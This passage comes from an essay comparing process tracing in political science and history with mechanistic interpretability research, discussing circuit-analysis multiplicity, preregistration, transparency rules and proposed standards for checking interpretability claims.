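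Comparative process tracing suggests how to take this further, with test prompts standing in for the rats and users' prompts for the humans. Suppose researchers find that the model refuses dangerous requests through a particular internal signal. They could look for the stage where the model is most likely to handle users' requests differently from test prompts, and measure the signal there. That stage might be recognising danger when a request is long, indirect or in another language. Biderman and colleagues similarly recommend testing explanations on inputs that keep the proposed mechanism intact but break the shortcuts that could imitate it. The refusal feature that worked on chats but failed on ordinary web text would not have passed such a check.

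After release, the company can keep measuring the signal on real traffic and watch for values outside the range seen in testing. Further training requires a new assessment because it can change the mechanism. Steel calls such changes structure-altering interventions. In the example that Trott repeats, an irrigation project let a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year, and villagers were better off at first. But landowners had to harvest quickly, so they rented machines instead of hiring their poorer neighbours, and the arrangements that had tied the two groups together broke down. An account of the village that was correct before the project would not have described it afterwards.

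## Which rules of procedure make a case study checkable, and do they help?

A case study involves many choices, such as which documents to read or which kind of ablation to use. If researchers explore freely and then report only the combination of choices that gives the most compelling account, readers never see the combinations that gave a different one. An honest researcher can do this too, for example by trying three metrics, keeping the one with a clear effect, and sincerely believing that the other two were badly chosen.

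Suppose, with invented numbers, that a correct explanation passes a test 90% of the time and a wrong one passes 10% of the time. A single pass multiplies the odds that the explanation is correct by 9. But if the analyst runs 20 independent tests like this and reports only one pass, a wrong explanation will pass at least one test 88% of the time, and a correct one almost always will. The reported pass then multiplies the reader's odds by only about 1.1.

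To measure how much freedom circuit researchers have, Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small under 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published work. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim about its size and whether it lay mostly in early, middle or late layers. Of the 7,561 combinations that produced a claim, two picked at random disagreed 73% of the time. The most common claim (41%) was a large circuit mostly in early layers, and the next (28%) was a small circuit mostly in late layers. An analyst who preferred either claim could have found defensible settings to support it.

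The 73% figure overstates the problem. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, so many claims differed only because the circuits differed in size. Average accuracy also varied with size, from 51% to 95%. Guessing would give 50%, so a careful analyst would have rejected the worst circuits. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the claim, 27% of pairs still disagreed, which is a lot for a claim as vague as "mostly in early layers".

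### Rules for writing things down

Social scientists have four main remedies. The simplest is to state the rival explanations, and the evidence each one predicts, before looking for that evidence. If defenders of the conspiracy theory about the Spanish-American War had written down beforehand whether they expected to find records of a plot, readers would know whether the theory had failed a hoop test or had never been given one.

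To preregister a case study, researchers deposit a dated plan in a public registry, naming the hypotheses, the sources and how they will weigh the evidence. They may depart from the plan, but readers can see where they did. The plan commits them to a judgement of likelihood made without knowing the result. It doesn't make the evidence stronger, because a likelihood ratio doesn't depend on when someone thought of the hypothesis. Historians often know the main documents already, but they can still register a plan before opening a new archive or starting a round of interviews.

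Another remedy is to link each claim to its source. In Annotation for Transparent Inquiry, a format developed with the Qualitative Data Repository at Syracuse University, the author attaches notes to passages of the published article. In a note, the author can quote the source at length, explain why it supports the claim and link to the document. The reader can then check both the fact and the inference, which an ordinary footnote seldom allows.

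Finally, researchers can report the evidence against their explanation. None of the six findings in the Chilean tax analysis favoured a rival over Fairfield's explanation. The evidence may have been that one-sided, but readers can judge this only if the author also describes the search for contrary findings.

### The dispute over transparency in political science

These practices became controversial when journals moved to require openness. By March 2019, 27 political science journals had signed a transparency statement that grew out of the Data Access and Research Transparency initiative. In 2015, more than 1,100 political scientists had signed a letter asking for a delay because they feared harm to qualitative research and to the people it studies. *The qualitative transparency deliberations* (Jacobs, Büthe and colleagues, 2021) reports on the discussions that followed, which involved several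 hundred scholars.

The participants found no single standard of transparency that suits every kind of qualitative research. They broadly agreed that researchers should explain how they generated their evidence, how they reached their conclusions, and what risks the people they studied faced. They valued sharing some source materials but opposed requiring all researchers to share everything. Jacobs and colleagues write in their summary of the findings that protecting the people studied should come first. An interview transcript from a repressive state, for example, could identify the speaker.

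*The Rush to Transparency* (Monroe 2018) also raises practical objections, including limited space in journals, the expense of collecting data and the time needed to prepare it for release. In the Chilean case, Fairfield's original narrative took 583 words, an appendix applying the four process-tracing tests took 1,324, and a draft of the formal Bayesian version took roughly 10,000. Her book on the subject contains 33 more cases. The Bayesian version also required several rounds of revising its numbers, which supports the complaint about false precision, since a precise figure can be fully transparent and still be a guess.

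### Is there evidence that the rules work?

There is very little evidence on whether these rules help. A direct test would be to give the same case file to two groups of analysts, ask one group to follow the rules, and compare how often each group reached the right answer and how well its members agreed. There seems to be no published trial like this for process tracing. Practitioners have described their experience, as in *Process Tracing as a Practical Evaluation Method*, which draws on six evaluations and discusses ways to reduce bias. But people who used a method can't know what they would have concluded without it. In the Chilean case, the formal analysis reached the same conclusion as the narrative, but the same researcher's judgement shaped both.

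In interpretability, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) offers a checklist for matching claims to evidence, which warns, for example, against inferring causation from a probe alone. Raters, including several language models, used a shared rubric to judge how far published claims went beyond their methods. For circuit discovery, their agreement was 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.2 found overclaiming in about half of 186 claims, while DeepSeek-V3 found it in about a third. The raters still disagreed considerably, and without a comparison group that rated the claims unaided, we can't tell whether the rubric helped.

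Mahale's data give a better idea of what a rule could achieve, because they show how often analyses would still disagree if everyone made one choice the same way.

| Choice that everyone makes alike | Pairs of analyses that still disagree |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 73.1% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Way of corrupting the prompt | 70.9% |
| Rule for choosing the circuit's size | 70.7% |
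| Search method | 70.2% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |

Standardising the metric would help most, and standardising the seed hardly at all. Preregistration prevents an analyst from selecting a result, but it doesn't make the result robust or remove this disagreement. Two honest analysts who fix different settings in advance will still reach different conclusions.

Mahale therefore proposes running every defensible combination and accepting a claim only if a large share lead to it, at least 80% under the loosest standard considered. The leading claim about GPT-2 Small reached 41%. This check is possible for networks but not for historians, who can't rerun an investigation thousands of times. However, it measures agreement, and analyses can agree for uninteresting reasons. All the circuits with 5,000 or more connections led to the same claim, but random sets of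 connections that large also led to only one claim.

### Disclosing assumptions and tracking claims

Other proposals from 2026 concern what researchers should disclose. After auditing how interpretability papers support their causal claims, Lin and Liu proposed five requirements:

1. Say in the abstract whether the main finding is a cause or only an association.
2. For a causal claim, name the strategy that is supposed to identify the cause.
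3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show what happens if it is violated, or name a finding that would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions change if the key assumptions fail.

The fifth requirement would matter most for the indirect-object circuit. Wang and colleagues' results contradict the assumption that the circuit contains every route to the answer, so they would have to explain how much of their causal claim still holds.

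This resembles Mahoney's point that a process-tracing test is only as strong as the generalization behind it. Process tracing also requires a specific rival explanation and the evidence it predicts. The assumption that patching activates no parallel route comes close to specifying such a rival, but the assumption that the metric reflects the behaviour does not, because it could fail in many ways that predict different results.

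Lan and colleagues want review to continue after publication, on a shared platform for replications, criticisms and negative results too small for a paper. One of their examples is an online forum comment by a researcher who re-tested the indirect-object circuit with another method, recovered only fractions of the original logit difference, and wasn't sure how to interpret the numbers. Someone deciding whether to rely on the circuit would want to know about the comment but could easily miss it.

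They also propose recording what each claim depends on, down to a particular plot or assumption. If an assumption proved false, the system would mark the claims that depend on it as doubtful and alert anyone following those claims. Annotation for Transparent Inquiry links a claim to its source, while this system would also link it to other claims. Links between claims suit a field where many papers rely on the same few methods.

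Their checklist tool is less convincing. It uses a language model to check whether a written explanation contains evidence for each of ten guidelines on minimal circuits. On a toy explanation of the indirect-object circuit, it marked eight as satisfied and found no evidence about repeated random seeds or ties between connections during pruning. The tool checks the text and not the experiment, so a well-written false explanation could score just as well.

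Lan and colleagues' hypothetical medical audit is a better model. In it, auditors recalculate a study's results with the logit difference instead of probability and find that several supposedly important components have little effect. They could not have discovered this by reading the study's prose. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) develops a way to do such checks at scale, using AI agents to check the code and try to replicate the results, and applies it to 30 interpretability studies by people and AI agents.

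### Thresholds fixed before the analysis

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) set four numerical thresholds before analysing a transformer with about 104,000 parameters that had learned to track nested brackets. An explanation had to match the network's outputs, its weights, and the effects of patching and ablating its components. McCann then tested the same explanation on four networks trained from other random seeds.

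| What had to match | Threshold | Original network | Four other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities (divergence) | Below 0.0001 | 0.00017 | 0.00002 to 0.00019 |
| Weights (largest squared error) | Below 0.001 | 0 | 0.26 to 0.30 |
| Patching effects (correlation) | Above 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.52 to 0.69 |
| Ablation effects (correlation) | Above 0.99 | 0.9997 | 0.52 to 0.69 |

The original network missed the first threshold by a factor of 1.74, and McCann reported a near miss instead of relaxing the threshold. McCann explains that the other three results were guaranteed passes. The "explanation" was the trained network itself with labels added, so the weights had to match. The predicted effects came from a method that is mathematically identical to the measurement, apart from small numerical errors. An explanation with the wrong labels would also have passed, so these passes have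 a likelihood ratio of 1.

The original plan was more demanding, requiring an explanation compiled from a separately written program and a different way of predicting the effects. In five networks, the correlation between those predictions and the measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59. McCann replaced both parts of the plan and gave reasons, including that the original prediction method is unreliable once training has nearly finished. Yet McCann describes a change to the training penalty as the project's only deviation from the plan. Fixing a number in advance offers little protection if the researcher can still change the procedure that produces it.

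The failures on the other networks were more useful. McCann next tested whether a sparse autoencoder trained on one network would work on another. At least 98% of features at the later sites appeared to match by the usual measure, but the autoencoder reconstructed the second network's activations worse than a constant average would have. Rotating the activations restored nearly all the lost accuracy. McCann then found much the same in nine Pythia models, though individual features still corresponded only partly after the rotation. Without a strict threshold, McCann might have counted a correlation of 0.6 as partial support and not investigated further.

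Mahale's study shows a different limit of advance planning, which can ensure that a result is reported but not that it comes from the right comparison. Mahale fixed the analysis beforehand and drafted an abstract for each possible outcome. One prediction was that the claims would disagree more than the circuits' behaviour did, by at least 10 percentage points. The gap was 33 points, which clearly met the prediction. But among circuits of equal size, the gap was below 10 points at six of the ten sizes. Mahale reported both the planned result and the equal-size comparison that undermines it.

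Some planning rules also fit poorly with how circuit researchers work. Researchers watch results come in and look for counterexamples, but an ordinary confidence interval assumes that the sample size was chosen without regard to the results. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) instead uses confidence sequences, which are series of intervals designed to remain valid whenever the researcher stops. The method also lets researchers use earlier results to choose the next examples. This removes one reason to restrict exploration, but it doesn't correct for trying several explanations and reporting only the best.

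### Verdicts in tiers

Mechanistic Validity, an online project last updated in May 2026, sorts circuit claims into tiers. Its website lists no authors, so readers can judge its verdicts only by the reasons given for them. The table simplifies the requirements in the project's *Verdicts*.

| Tier | Main evidence added | Example on the website |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | A precise claim, a measurement and a prediction that could fail | A feature that correlates with nouns |
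| Causally suggestive | Ablation does more damage than a random control | The indirect-object circuit |
| Mechanistically supported | The mechanism is sufficient, specific and consistent | The circuit that completes a range of years |
| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree | Induction heads, as the strongest candidate |
| Validated within scope | Every part is explained and a new numerical prediction succeeds | Modular addition in a small transformer |

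Two other verdicts are not part of this ranking. A claim is disconfirmed if the evidence contradicts it, and underdetermined if the evidence is about equally likely under several explanations. In process tracing, such evidence has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Readers of a paper that reported a claim as underdetermined would know which experiment to run next.

The ranking lets a claim rise no higher than its weakest kind of evidence allows, whereas in Bayesian process tracing one very strong finding can outweigh several weak ones. The stricter rule stops researchers from calling a circuit validated on the basis of many patching results alone, but it can also hold back a true claim. For a claim to leave the lowest tier, ablating the mechanism has to harm performance, and backup heads can prevent that harm. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* passes the indirect-object circuit on this point,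 citing large effects from ablating each name mover, although ablating all of them together did little harm.

Other placements are debatable. The circuit for years is placed a tier above the indirect-object circuit, though both failed all three of Shi and colleagues' tests. The top example is modular addition, but researchers now dispute whether networks ever use the clock algorithm for that task. According to Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles*, the framework can't be gamed, because more evidence of one kind can't make up for missing evidence of another. But authors still choose the scope of the claim, the tolerance for a match and the controls, and each of these choices can make a tier easier to reach.

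None of these proposals presents itself as process tracing, so the comparison below is the author's own.

| Proposal | Closest practice in process tracing | What process tracing would add |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and Liu's disclosure norm | Stating the generalization behind a test | A named rival for each assumption that might fail |
| Lan and colleagues' claim tracking | Annotated sources | How strongly each finding favours one explanation over another |
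| McCann's thresholds | Stating the expected evidence beforehand | How often a rival would pass |
| Mahale's share of agreeing analyses | None | Whether the claim that most analyses support is true |
| Mechanistic Validity's tiers | The four tests | A separate weight for each finding |

### Box-ticking and exploration

Checklists can encourage researchers to treat requirements as a formality. Lin and Liu accept that sections on assumptions could be written for show, and want reviewers to distinguish real tests from boilerplate. Lan and colleagues would keep guidelines minimal and open to revision. Neither proposal fully solves the problem of McCann's guaranteed passes, where a conscientious researcher met precise standards that were impossible to fail. Authors could guard against this by stating how likely a wrong explanation would be to meet each requirement.

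Others fear that early standards would stifle exploration. Lan and colleagues reply that early drafts expose disagreements, and that a larger, more varied field would be harder to organise later. But a premature standard can still do harm: if the field had ranked circuits by faithfulness in 2022, the smaller indirect-object circuit would have ranked above the fuller one. Requiring researchers to disclose assumptions or failed analyses carries less of this risk than requiring a particular score, because nobody has to know yet what a good circuit looks like.

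Anyone with the code and weights can repeat a circuit analysis, which is an advantage over history. Miller and colleagues showed that such checks are useful when they re-tested published circuits and got different scores. Circuit researchers also have no informants to protect, although a company may keep its model private. These advantages may not mean that circuit research needs fewer rules, because published code usually contains the analysis that the researcher kept, not the ones that failed. Lan and colleagues add that checking other people's work brings little credit, so much of it may never happen.

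Exploration and testing can also be reported separately. The checklist in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* is "not meant to discourage exploratory work", and a paper with a modest, clearly bounded claim satisfies it. A researcher could explore one set of prompts and random seeds without a plan, then finalize the explanation, its main rival, the code and the predicted results before running new prompts and seeds. Historians rarely have a second archive to reserve for testing, but circuit researchers can usually generate new prompts in minutes.
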